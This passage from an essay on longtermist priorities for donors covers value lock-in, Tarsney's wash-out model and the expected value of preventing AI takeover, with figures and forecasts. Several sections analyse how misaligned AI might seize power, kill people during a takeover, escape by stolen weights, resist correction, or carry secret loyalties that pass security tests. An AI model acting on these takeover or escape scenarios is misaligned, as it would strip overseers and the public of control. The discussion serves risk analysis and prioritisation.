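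MacAskill also points to how often rulers have tried to entrench their beliefs. The Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and their faith had vanished from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. These cases show that rulers will probably try to lock in their beliefs once they can. They are weaker evidence that rulers will succeed, since Elizabeth undid Mary's work almost at once and Pol Pot, another of MacAskill's examples, held power for less than four years. The argument that lock-in will happen therefore depends on technology that nobody has built yet.

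Critics raised similar doubts about MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which compares society to molten glass that people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that society is malleable now, that people can shape future values, and that history moves from early flexibility to later rigidity. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book confuses values ceasing to change with other matters. Separating these questions helps, because values could stop changing in a world with many rulers and keep changing under a single one.

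Even Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls lock-in one of the argument's weakest points and describes the main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" (Cold Takes, *Weak point in "most important century"*).

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected outcome, so removing a third of it shrinks the typical distance by only about 18%. On this estimate, most of what determines how good the future is would still be open in 2100. But a third would be an enormous amount for one century to settle if civilisation lasts for millions of years.

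### Tarsney's model of effects that fade

Tarsney gives a mathematical form to the wash-out objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on catastrophes that could destroy civilisation would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

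The second option fades because of what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events. One kind destroys a civilisation that the money helped to save. The other kind creates a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, perhaps because another species evolves intelligence or aliens arrive. Either way, the original effort no longer makes a difference. If such events happen at a constant rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. (Here t is time, not the benefit in the earlier formula.) For a civilisation that stays on Earth, the expected value is

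EV = p × v × ∫ e⁻ʳᵗ dt

where p is the change in the probability of survival, v is the value of civilisation per year, and the integral runs until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at 500 million years. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r. This is the L of the lock-in formula, so an event rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an effect that lasts 10,000 years on average.

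Tarsney deliberately chooses a pessimistic p. If everyone spent all their working hours for a thousand years on improving the chance of survival, they could presumably raise it by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, which gives a p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion. Tarsney sets v at six billion years of healthy life per year, so the money buys 0.00012 healthy years for each year the difference lasts. At that rate, matching the health programmes takes about 83 million years. Preventing catastrophe is the better choice only if r is below 0.000000012 a year.

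The threshold is much easier to meet if people settle other stars. In Tarsney's second model, they start a thousand years from now, travel at a tenth of the speed of light and support 300 million people around the average star. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, so effects that last longer also reach far more people. Preventing catastrophe is then the better choice if r is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. Reducing r from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes preventing catastrophe 10,000 times as valuable.

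These thresholds depend heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and life in the Solar System became a hundred times as valuable as today, preventing catastrophe would be worth more than the health programmes for an Earthbound civilisation that faced less than one nullifying event about every 170 years. Tarsney also warns against relying on single values. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is then no more than one in a million, makes preventing catastrophe about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes.

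Tarsney is uneasy about that result because nearly all the value comes from a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff. Under pessimistic assumptions, the combined probability could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Anyone who refuses to act on such small probabilities could accept every number in the model and still choose the health programmes.

The model starts a thousand years from now, so p, not the later event rate r, covers everything that could go wrong before then, including the AI transition. Anyone using the model to value a change in the law therefore has to reduce p for the chance that the law disappears in the 2030s. A low r does not offset this reduction.

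Tarsney suspects that r, the rate of nullifying events, is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it themselves. If institutions faced one nullifying event every 10,000 years and survival one every million years, the same change in probability would last a hundred times longer for survival and, in the space model, be worth about 14 million times as much. But Tarsney offers the difference in rates mostly as an intuition, and MacAskill's mechanisms would lower the rate for institutions. Neither estimates that rate.

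MacAskill also argues that extinction is less of an exception to wash-out than people think. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and gives roughly even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If these other civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of AI systems. Anyone who calls that a lasting loss is judging one long-lived civilisation to be better than another, so they can't consistently dismiss every other attempt to influence what kind of civilisation lasts.

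### When the direction of an effect is unknown

Wash-out makes distant effects small, while cluelessness means having no good basis for saying whether those effects are good or bad overall. The two problems call for different responses, because longer-lasting effects reduce wash-out but make cluelessness worse.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), which Tarsney cites, Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of cluelessness. In the simple form, there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. If you hold a door for a stranger, you may change whom they meet and which children are eventually born, but as far as you can tell those children are as likely to do great good as great harm, so the possibilities cancel out. In the complex form, there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria affects population, economic growth and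 politics, and each of those could help or harm later generations.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) analyses the problem using imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a range rather than a single number. Suppose an act brings a certain benefit of 10 now and a lasting effect of either +1,000 or −1,000. If the chance that the lasting effect is good lies anywhere from 40% to 65%, the act's expected value lies between −190 and +310. The benefit of 10 barely changes this range, and because the range includes both negative and positive values, the calculation doesn't settle whether to act. Tarsney avoids this by assuming precise probabilities, but acknowledges that the case for longtermism may be weaker without them.

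This problem affects malaria charities as well as speculative work on AI, because saving a child also has consequences that nobody can trace. A donor who still wants to support such a charity has to set aside the effects whose direction is unknown.

### The demand for a specific reason

The reviewers who told animal charities to ignore most benefits after the transition made an exception for benefits that charities have a specific reason to expect. That reason must hold in a fair share of the possible transformed worlds, and there must be no equally strong reason to expect the opposite.

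They reject the reply that even a tiny chance of helping is worth taking because so many animals might live in the future. They argue that uncertainty grows so quickly after the transition that a project is about as likely to harm animals as to help them. If a project has a one in a million chance of sparing a trillion animals and the same chance of condemning a trillion, its expected effect is zero, and it would still be zero if the trillion became a quadrillion. But if the chance of harm were 10% lower than the chance of help, the project would spare 100,000 animals in expectation, and that figure would grow with the number of animals at stake. The objection therefore works only if the two chances are equal or nobody can tell which is larger.

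The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, an example from the same reviewers, gives every being a right against genetic changes that threaten its "integrity or vital and healthy functioning". If governments locked in this well-intentioned rule, it might prevent anyone from altering farmed animals so that they feel less pain. Whether it did would depend on how its enforcer understood "integrity". An AI that consulted its original self about every dispute might give the same mistaken answer for a million years, because error correction preserves original mistakes along with good ideas.

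In the lock-in formula, such a clause has a negative d, and a large L multiplies the harm. This is a reason to prefer general principles or fair procedures to specific instructions about hens. It is also a reason to prevent bad lock-in, so that later people are free to correct mistakes. The United States already directs its agriculture department to buy surplus farm products. If AI enforced a similar law, farms could keep running after people had stopped eating meat, so such a law would be worth opposing. The reviewers tentatively ranked this kind of work first among projects aimed at the transformed era, although they had found no concrete opportunity ready for large amounts of money.

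### Is zero too low?

Some people who campaigned against slavery or for wider voting rights before the industrial revolution had lasting effects, in roughly the direction they intended. This is evidence against assuming that no early action can have effects that outlast a great transformation. It is weaker evidence for a donor choosing a project today, because we remember the causes that lasted and forget the ones that didn't. The industrial revolution also left humans in control of their governments, which transformative AI may not.

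A small expected effect should still be counted. If a project had a 2% chance of a lasting benefit and a 1% chance of an equally large lasting harm, each a hundred times the size of its ordinary benefits, counting the lasting effects would double the project's value. However, few donors can tell a 2% chance from a 1% chance in a world they can barely imagine, and small errors in such estimates easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

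One way to deal with this is to reduce less reliable estimates more. Suppose projects' true lasting effects and donors' errors in estimating them both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 units respectively. The best guess for any project is then about 1% of its estimate, since 1² ÷ (1² + 10²) ≈ 0.01. Among a hundred projects with no lasting effect, the most impressive would seem to do about 25 units of good, which the correction reduces to 0.25. If a donor had specific evidence that cut the typical error to 1 unit, they could keep half the estimate.

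This supports using the reviewers' rule to screen proposals, but a gradual discount makes better use of the evidence. Under a strict rule, a slightly more convincing story can turn a project worth nothing into one worth more than everything else, which rewards persuasive advocates. However, a gradual discount can still leave an astronomical value, because if the true effects and the errors are both a billion times larger, the donor still keeps 1%. To resist that conclusion, a donor has to argue that the direction of the effect is unknown or, like Tarsney's more cautious readers, refuse to base the decision on minuscule probabilities.

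MacAskill accepts that it isn't enough to show that lasting influence is possible in principle. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says that the case for such work "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, and warns that its own suggestions are not deeply vetted. A donor considering one of those suggestions should first check how the effects of today's work would survive the transition, because arguments about the ten thousand years after that apply equally to competing proposals.

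## What losing control would change

If AI systems take over, the laws and constitutions that today's work could improve will probably stop mattering. Some donors conclude that preventing a takeover is the only work worth funding. Whether they are right depends on how likely humans are to lose control and how much worse the future would be if they did.

### Ways of losing control

In a takeover, AI systems seize power against people's wishes. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, described what this would be like in a Toronto lecture in November 2026, reported by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. In his scenario, AI systems would pursue their goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. A president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

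A takeover might not kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that about a quarter of takeovers by misaligned AI would lead to human extinction, and that on average about half the people now alive would die. AI systems might kill people to win or keep power or, less probably, because they wanted people dead. The largest danger comes from industrial growth so fast that it boils the oceans or uses up the planet for materials. Even if people survived, they would have no say in what happened to the rest of the universe, and according to the essay, the long-run future would probably be much less good.

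People could also lose control without a seizure of power. Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and others call this gradual disempowerment. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How humans could lose power without an AI takeover*, Duvenaud discusses how people could gradually lose their economic and political leverage, and how their property rights could erode. A government that doesn't need human workers, soldiers or taxpayers has less reason to listen to its citizens.

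Owning shares may not protect people for long. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that today's owners would have to keep moving their wealth into new kinds of capital, which could include AI systems or even minds. They could try to buy a slice of everything, as an index fund does, but the essay argues that this would probably not be fully possible in such an economy.

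Finally, people could give control away on purpose. One commenter on the essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* imagined a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, serving a fixed term as a "guardian" in a world government, after which people could elect a different model or end the arrangement. Handing over control means losing it only if people cannot take it back. Even then, the result could be far better than a violent takeover if people had thought about the decision for a long time and had good evidence about the AI's values.

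If a few people used AI to seize power, it might look much like an AI takeover to everyone else, but humans would still be in control, and what followed would depend on what those few people wanted. In a paper summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military robots that pass every security test. Senior officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan the coup.

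### How likely is a takeover?

Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. The reported estimates are about 10% for the first of those years (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and close to 50% over all three if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

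A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk has to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years. That rate is far above the obsolescence rates that charity evaluators use, and it covers only one of the events that could end a project's benefits.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If that figure and the 10% rest on the same assumptions, such a system, once built, would have about a 30% chance of taking over during the year.

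Other well-known estimates are much lower. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance of catastrophe this century below 20%. Ord's *The Precipice* estimated a one in ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (a near-total and permanent loss of humanity's prospects) within a hundred years. MacAskill also cites a Metaculus forecast and a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

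| Who | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |
| MacAskill | Extinction, permanent disempowerment or similar, from any cause | This century | Under 20% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Metaculus | Human extinction | This century | About 4% |
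| Superforecasters | Human extinction | This century | 1% |

The estimates differ partly because people are forecasting different things. If only a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, a 4% chance of extinction is compatible with a 16% chance of takeover. The remaining disagreement is large. Christiano sees more risk in the next three years than Ord saw in a century, although Ord's estimate is several years older. The 50% estimate is also conditional, so a donor who expects AI companies to take precautions has reason to use a lower number.

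### Does misalignment make other work pointless?

In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky lists problems ranging from imbalances of power to the rights of digital people, and says they "seem irrelevant" if misaligned AI defeats humanity. Karnofsky puts misalignment first but stays open to work on the other problems. Some donors go further and see no point in working on anything else until the danger has passed.

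That conclusion confuses a chance of losing some benefits with a certainty of losing all of them. Suppose a project delivers n before humans could lose control and t afterwards, and achieves nothing more if they do lose it. With a chance p of losing control, the project is still worth

n + (1 − p)t

If n is 40 and t is 60, a 10% chance of losing control reduces the project's value from 100 to 94, a 50% chance reduces it to 70, and a 90% chance reduces it to 46. The value never falls below 40, because losing control in 2029 would not undo a year that a hen spent outside a cage in 2027.

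The formula undervalues projects whose benefits would partly survive a takeover. If half the people now alive would survive one, a child whom a malaria charity saves this year might still grow up under AI rule. With a 50% chance of takeover, the charity would lose about a quarter of the later years of life it expected to provide, assuming survivors live as long as they otherwise would.

Discounting a project's value by the overall probability of takeover, p, can also be too generous. If the project pays off only when superintelligence arrives, the relevant risk is that of takeover in those worlds, which may be 30% when the overall risk is 10%. But a donor who has already included AI takeover in an obsolescence rate would count the risk twice by subtracting p as well.

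Researchers at Rethink Priorities compare the argument with one about nuclear war. Very little that people do today would matter after a worldwide nuclear war either, yet hardly anyone thinks all other work should stop until the danger is gone. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at one in 1,000 over a century, a hundredth of his figure for AI. The researchers call this a difference in degree. They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be more complete than a nuclear one, and that work on AI now may be like work on nuclear weapons in 1943, when the technology was still taking shape.

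The comparison shows that other work keeps much of its value. It gives less support to leaving budgets as they are, because a hundredfold difference in risk is a good reason to spend more on the larger risk.

Some projects become more valuable because control is at risk. *Notes on fatalities* points out that rogue AI systems might kill many people in failed attempts to gain power, perhaps with a pandemic. Measures that could not prevent a takeover in the long run might still prevent some of those deaths. The Rethink Priorities researchers add that many terrible futures, including permanent totalitarian rule and a vast expansion of factory farming, leave people or animals alive. Reducing the risk of those outcomes becomes more important as they become more probable.

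One reader objected that this analysis misses the main reason to prioritise work on AI, which is that it could do much more good than anything else. Other projects could keep all their value and still come second. The researchers replied that they had deliberately set that question aside. Answering it requires estimating how much good preventing a takeover would do.

### What prevention is worth

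By the basic formula, a project that moves a probability δ from loss of control to human control is worth

V = δ(W_H − W_L)

where W_H is the value of the human future that replaces the takeover and W_L is the value of the future under AI. Someone who thinks a takeover is very likely has no special reason to fund prevention unless the money would actually make it less likely. A 50% risk that nobody can reduce offers a donor nothing, while a 5% risk that falls easily may be an excellent opportunity.

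The gap can be large even for donors who ignore future generations. If a takeover would kill half of about eight billion people, reducing its probability by one in a million saves 4,000 lives on average. If that reduction costs $1 million, each life saved costs $250. But if $1 million buys a reduction of only one in a billion, the cost per life rises to $250,000, and some health charities would save more lives for the same money. Nobody can measure reductions this small, so the comparison depends on judgement about which work helps.

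δ can even be negative. The Rethink Priorities researchers warn that some work on AI, including work meant to make it safer, could bring dangerous systems closer. A grant that did this would increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

### How bad would AI rule be?

Christiano wrote an essay asking when an unaligned AI would be a "good successor" to humanity. He counts an AI as a good successor if handing it the universe would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must produce more than 90% of the value that aligned AI would.

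Christiano disputes the common feeling that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. He argues that AI systems may turn out more like companies. An automated PepsiCo could spread through space pursuing some equivalent of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value. An AI might also deserve kindness and still make terrible use of the resources in space. People could easily confuse whether an AI deserves kindness with whether it would use those resources well, especially as developers will be able to train AI systems to win sympathy.

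Christiano thought that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors, and guessed that they would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment. More thought might lower that figure to zero or raise it above 90%. If an aligned future is worth 100 and a worthless one zero, recovering 25% reduces the gap from 100 to 75, which would rarely change a donor's priorities. Recovering 90% would reduce the gap to 10, so preventing alignment failure would be only a tenth as valuable.

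W_L could also be negative. A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that an indifferent AI might create vast numbers of worker systems that suffer, if pain were an efficient way to direct them. Another pointed out that an AI with worthless aims might take over regions where valuable alien life would otherwise flourish, making its takeover worse than a nuclear war that killed only humans. If W_L were −50, the gap would be 150, and preventing a takeover would be worth more than preventing extinction.

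*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the usual low estimates of this value often rely on the stereotype of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, when AI systems may be much less alien than that. It tentatively concludes that, on a purely utilitarian view that counts all welfare equally, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and might be neutral. It finds alignment much more clearly valuable for anyone who cares specifically about preserving humanity or helping people alive now.

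Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument misses the main considerations for utilitarians who care about the scale of the long-run future. Christiano had earlier suggested that if an AI wants a certain kind of object, and those objects happen to have valuable experiences, the total value will probably still be small compared with what a civilisation could achieve by aiming at such experiences. An interesting AI with humanlike concepts may still aim at something other than valuable experiences, so W_L can be low even if the stereotype is wrong.

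Christiano concluded that people should strongly prefer aligned AI even if they knew how to build a good successor. With aligned AI, they could keep thinking and hand over later if they still wanted to, but handing over first could be impossible to undo.

### A human dictator or an AI?

W_H needs the same scrutiny as W_L, because the humans who keep control may be few and cruel. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson begins by observing that people fall far short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and ordinary life does too. Developers can monitor an AI far more closely than a society can monitor its members, and they can spend much of its training rewarding kindness and honesty. Davidson therefore expects an average AI to behave better than an average person.

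However, the people and AI systems that would seize power are not typical, so an AI takeover could be worse than a human one even if AI systems have better values on average. Suppose human values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, because we know less about them. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who do so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

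Davidson thinks this view is too pessimistic about AI. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it accepts correction and respects the rules, so training that fails to make an AI obedient could still make it fairly kind. People who seize power are more likely to be narcissistic and callous, and some want revenge or enjoy cruelty. They may also be worse than a superintelligence at avoiding disastrous mistakes. In what Forethought labels a rough research note, Davidson tentatively concludes that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

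According to the note, a serious reason for doubt is that developers increasingly train AI on tasks a computer can score automatically, such as writing software. This could produce systems whose goal is to finish tasks efficiently and which would fill the future with something of no value to anyone.

In a comment on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, evhub argued that Davidson's conclusion holds only if alignment is easy, because if it is hard, AI is more likely to take over and its values are likely to be worse. This argument gets some support from Christiano's recent view, reported by Patel, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

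Another commenter thought that AI was much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, because almost nobody wants a world without people. A reply noted that every past dictator needed soldiers, workers and allies, while one with advanced AI could replace them all. The first commenter thought that most people would still want real human company, and that a brutal regime with survivors leaves some chance of recovery. Extinction leaves none, though advanced AI might also make recovery less likely by keeping such a regime in power.

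Alignment researchers mostly change the outcome in close cases. One commenter therefore compared worlds where alignment narrowly fails with worlds where it narrowly succeeds. An AI whose alignment narrowly failed would probably keep some human values, so the difference in value between these worlds could be smaller than the difference between a typical AI takeover and a typical human future.

For a donor, the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on which human future replaces it. Suppose broad human control is worth 60, rule by a small group 20 and AI rule 10. Reducing the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point is then worth 0.5 if broad control replaces it, but only 0.1 if rule by a small group does. If AI rule is instead worth 30, replacing it with rule by a small group does harm. Work that makes AI more obedient without limiting who can give it orders could lead to that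 replacement.

Some measures reduce both dangers. Better security makes it harder for a dictator to steal a powerful AI and for the AI to escape. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their AIs' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI and let anyone who copies them run it. Audits for secret loyalties, and rules that require governments to buy AI from several independent suppliers, would also make coups harder.

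### Preventing loss or improving what humans keep

Even broad human control could waste most of the future. MacAskill separates surviving, which means avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, which means how good the future is if we survive. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the two:

EV = S × F

S is the chance of surviving this century. F is the value of the future if we survive, as a percentage of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve. A future counts as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

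MacAskill suggests, as an illustration close to his own views, that the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the value of the future if we survive (F) is 10% of the best possible. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best possible. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

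The ratio depends heavily on both inputs, as other values of S and F show.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

If Christiano's 50% were the chance of failing to survive, flourishing would still offer nine times as much room for improvement as survival on MacAskill's estimate of F. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether F is that low. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* accepts that survival matters more if a surviving civilisation would very probably reach a near-best future. MacAskill thinks it would not, because a world that seems like utopia to us might still fall far short of what is possible. Someone with more modest ideas about the best possible future could put F at 90%, which would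 reverse the ranking.

The model also assumes that F is positive. Anyone who expects human civilisation to create more suffering than happiness would count survival as a loss. Work to prevent that suffering, or to prevent a dictatorship, falls under flourishing here.

Another reason to value survival less is that a world at high risk of catastrophe may also be badly run in other ways. MacAskill's colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But 95% of the catastrophes that a donor could prevent occur in the badly run world, so the average F in the worlds saved is only 1.9%. Preventing catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what one would estimate from the average F of 10%.

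All these figures describe how much room there is to improve, not what the next dollar can achieve. Forethought guesses that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival and is 10 to 100 times as neglected, but is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Together, these guesses would make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. MacAskill claims only that the two are roughly comparable, and names the difficulty of making progress as the best argument against prioritising flourishing. His caution seems right, since the case for a large multiple depends on a guess about work that has barely begun.

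Public attitudes make the guess harder. At the US government's usual value of about $10 million per life, Americans would in principle pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. Few would pay anything to ensure that distant galaxies are put to good use. This lack of interest leaves the subject neglected, but it also makes political support hard to win. MacAskill replies that preventing AI takeover once seemed just as hopeless, until years of early research created organisations worth funding. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from one success how often such efforts fail.

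Time may also be short. Forethought says that work on flourishing looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away, because new fields take years to develop. Under Christiano's forecast, many of the projects would have less than three years.

*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* raises another difficulty for people who think humanity will probably lose control. If survival is likely, the futures in which we survive mostly look like the one we expected, but if it is unlikely, something unusual must have saved us, perhaps a coup, an attack on data centres or the collapse of civilisation. That event may also have undone whatever policy a donor had improved.

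The surviving worlds would also differ more from one another. For example, governments might save humanity by regulating AI unexpectedly well, or by blundering into a nuclear war that stopped AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies could improve the future in the first case and make it worse in the second. A donor who expects humanity to survive only through a surprise like these has little idea which reforms would help.

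Planning only for worlds where humanity survives can change moral beliefs as well as forecasts. Suppose a donor thinks that humans may be special in a way that makes machines of human intelligence impossible and also gives animals less moral weight. Survival is more likely if such machines are impossible, so assuming survival makes it more likely that humans are special. In the essay's example, the donor's confidence that animals have as much moral weight as humans falls from 59% to 34%. This result depends on linking the possibility of such machines to the moral weight of animals, which many people would treat as separate questions.

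### Making a misaligned AI's rule less bad

Donors could also try to improve the futures that humans do not control. The value of this work is the chance of losing control times the increase in W_L, the value of those futures. If the chance is 25%, raising W_L by two points is worth 0.5 points. Reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point is worth the same if futures that humans control are 50 points better than those they do not.

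On MacAskill's numbers, humanity does not survive in 20% of futures. If AI systems remained active in all of those futures, making them as good as possible would add 0.20 in expected value, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. That is ten times the gain from guaranteeing survival, because on the same numbers a human future reaches only 10% of its potential. Nobody knows how to make a misaligned AI create the best possible world, but a donor who thinks human rule would usually go badly should at least ask whether a better AI successor could be easier to bring about than a better human future.

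Forethought recommends that developers give AI values that would guide people well if alignment works and still lead to a good future if the AI disempowers humanity. Davidson suggests that a company could train a programming AI in a simulated firm, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and sometimes have evaluators judge whether it was helpful, honest and harmless while it worked. This might make the AI both less likely to take over and kinder if it did.

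An AI that took control might spare people if it cared about them even a little. *Notes on fatalities* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. The essay gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to do this, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That leaves about a 70% chance that people would survive the expansion for this reason. A small motive would do much less to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI win.

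One reader objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans may still give them nothing. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy, and an AI might prefer the galaxy to sparing humans. The essay's reply is that people often make small sacrifices to avoid destroying others, even when they care about much larger goals. We don't know whether AI training produces that kind of restraint, so an AI that says it likes humans has not shown that it would give up anything for them.

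Another proposal would make a takeover less attractive to AI systems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and MacAskill suggest training them to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20% chance of seizing everything and would otherwise get nothing. If it valued every unit equally, people would have to offer it more than 20% of all resources for it to prefer the offer to attempting a takeover. If it scored each outcome by the square root of its share, just over 4% would be enough. The AI would also have to believe that people would hand over what they promised.

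Christiano regarded research on good successors as a backup plan that few people had studied. Partial success in this research could be worse than failure. One commenter feared that an AI that cared about preserving humanity but about nothing else we value would be far worse than extinction, because it might keep people alive in terrible conditions. Anyone who tries to give AI a minimal concern for humans should therefore include their wellbeing and wishes, and test whether the AI still respects both when doing so makes its task harder.

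## Animal welfare in each future

Animals have no say in their treatment in any of the four futures. If humans lost control, something else would decide how animals are treated, and whether animals gained or lost would depend on what humans would otherwise have done. Estimating the effect on animals therefore requires a view on whether people with advanced AI would help animals, ignore them or farm more of them.

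### If the world stays recognisable

Today's campaigns can keep helping animals for as long as the world stays recognisable. Nobody knows how long that will be, so work that helps quickly has an advantage. The commenter Hazo compared the delays in *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*

Beef supply responds slowly to demand, because American cattle are 18 to 22 months old at slaughter and most of the next year and a half's supply is already alive. If people eat less beef, the price falls first and farmers raise fewer cattle later. If a campaign against eating beef succeeded a year before an upheaval, it might spare no cows. Chickens raised for meat live four to six weeks, but they come from breeding flocks that live about 16 months, a figure Hazo got from an AI model. Breeders would keep supplying chicks until they decided to retire their older birds early.

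| Change | Cause of the delay | Time before animals benefit |
|---|---|---|
| People eat less beef | The cattle are already alive | 18 to 22 months |
| People eat less chicken | Breeding flocks take time to shrink | Probably less than for beef |
| Farmers give up cages | They have to convert or build barns | Months to years |
| Farmers switch to slower-growing chickens | Breeders have to expand several generations in turn | One to two years or more |
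| Slaughterhouses install better stunning machines | Installation | Almost none once the machine works |
| Cultivated meat replaces farmed meat | No industrial production exists yet | Probably too long |

Another advantage of machines is that a single one in a hatchery or slaughterhouse can affect a great many animals, because a few hatcheries supply many farms, which send their animals to a few slaughterhouses. Campaigns also work faster when their target can make the change itself. A shrimp producer can switch on a stunner, while a supermarket has to persuade its suppliers, who may have to persuade theirs.

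Cage-free campaigns with more counterfactual impact can take longer to help hens. If a huge buyer's promise surprises egg producers, the hens have to wait while farmers build new barns. Producers who already expected the promise may have barns ready, but then the campaign made less difference.

A reader who works on corporate campaigns thought Hazo too pessimistic about slower-growing chickens. Breeders have already built up flocks to meet earlier promises, so expanding them now takes a year or two. The same reader pointed out that a chicken's breed affects its welfare much more than the way it dies. This difference matters more than the delay, because a benefit that starts two years late keeps 81% of its value at an obsolescence rate of 10% a year. To match a stunner installed today, a better breed has to do only 1.2 times as much good per year, if both benefits last equally long once they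 begin. At a rate of 25%, it has to do 1.8 times as much.

Another exchange concerned campaigns to delay new farms. One reader observed that if farming will end in ten years and a farm takes five years to build, delaying construction by five years is as good as preventing it. A second replied that the delay prevents five years of farming whether farming ends in ten years or in twenty. Both are right, because a shorter deadline doesn't change the value of the delay but reduces the value of alternatives whose benefits would last longer. A project that saves four animals a year indefinitely would save 80 over twenty years, compared with 50 for a project that saves five a year for only ten years. If farming ends after ten years, the first project saves 40 and the second still saves 50.

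### Would farming survive under human control?

*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* (McKay, 2026) lists the steps needed for cultivated meat to end animal farming. Somebody has to direct AI at the problem, scientists have to finish the research, companies have to build factories, regulators have to approve the products, politicians have to lift bans and shoppers have to want the meat. Many people who expect superintelligence assume that it will make cultivated meat cheap and that farming will then end. Dickens criticised McKay's analysis for assuming that institutions would stay the same.

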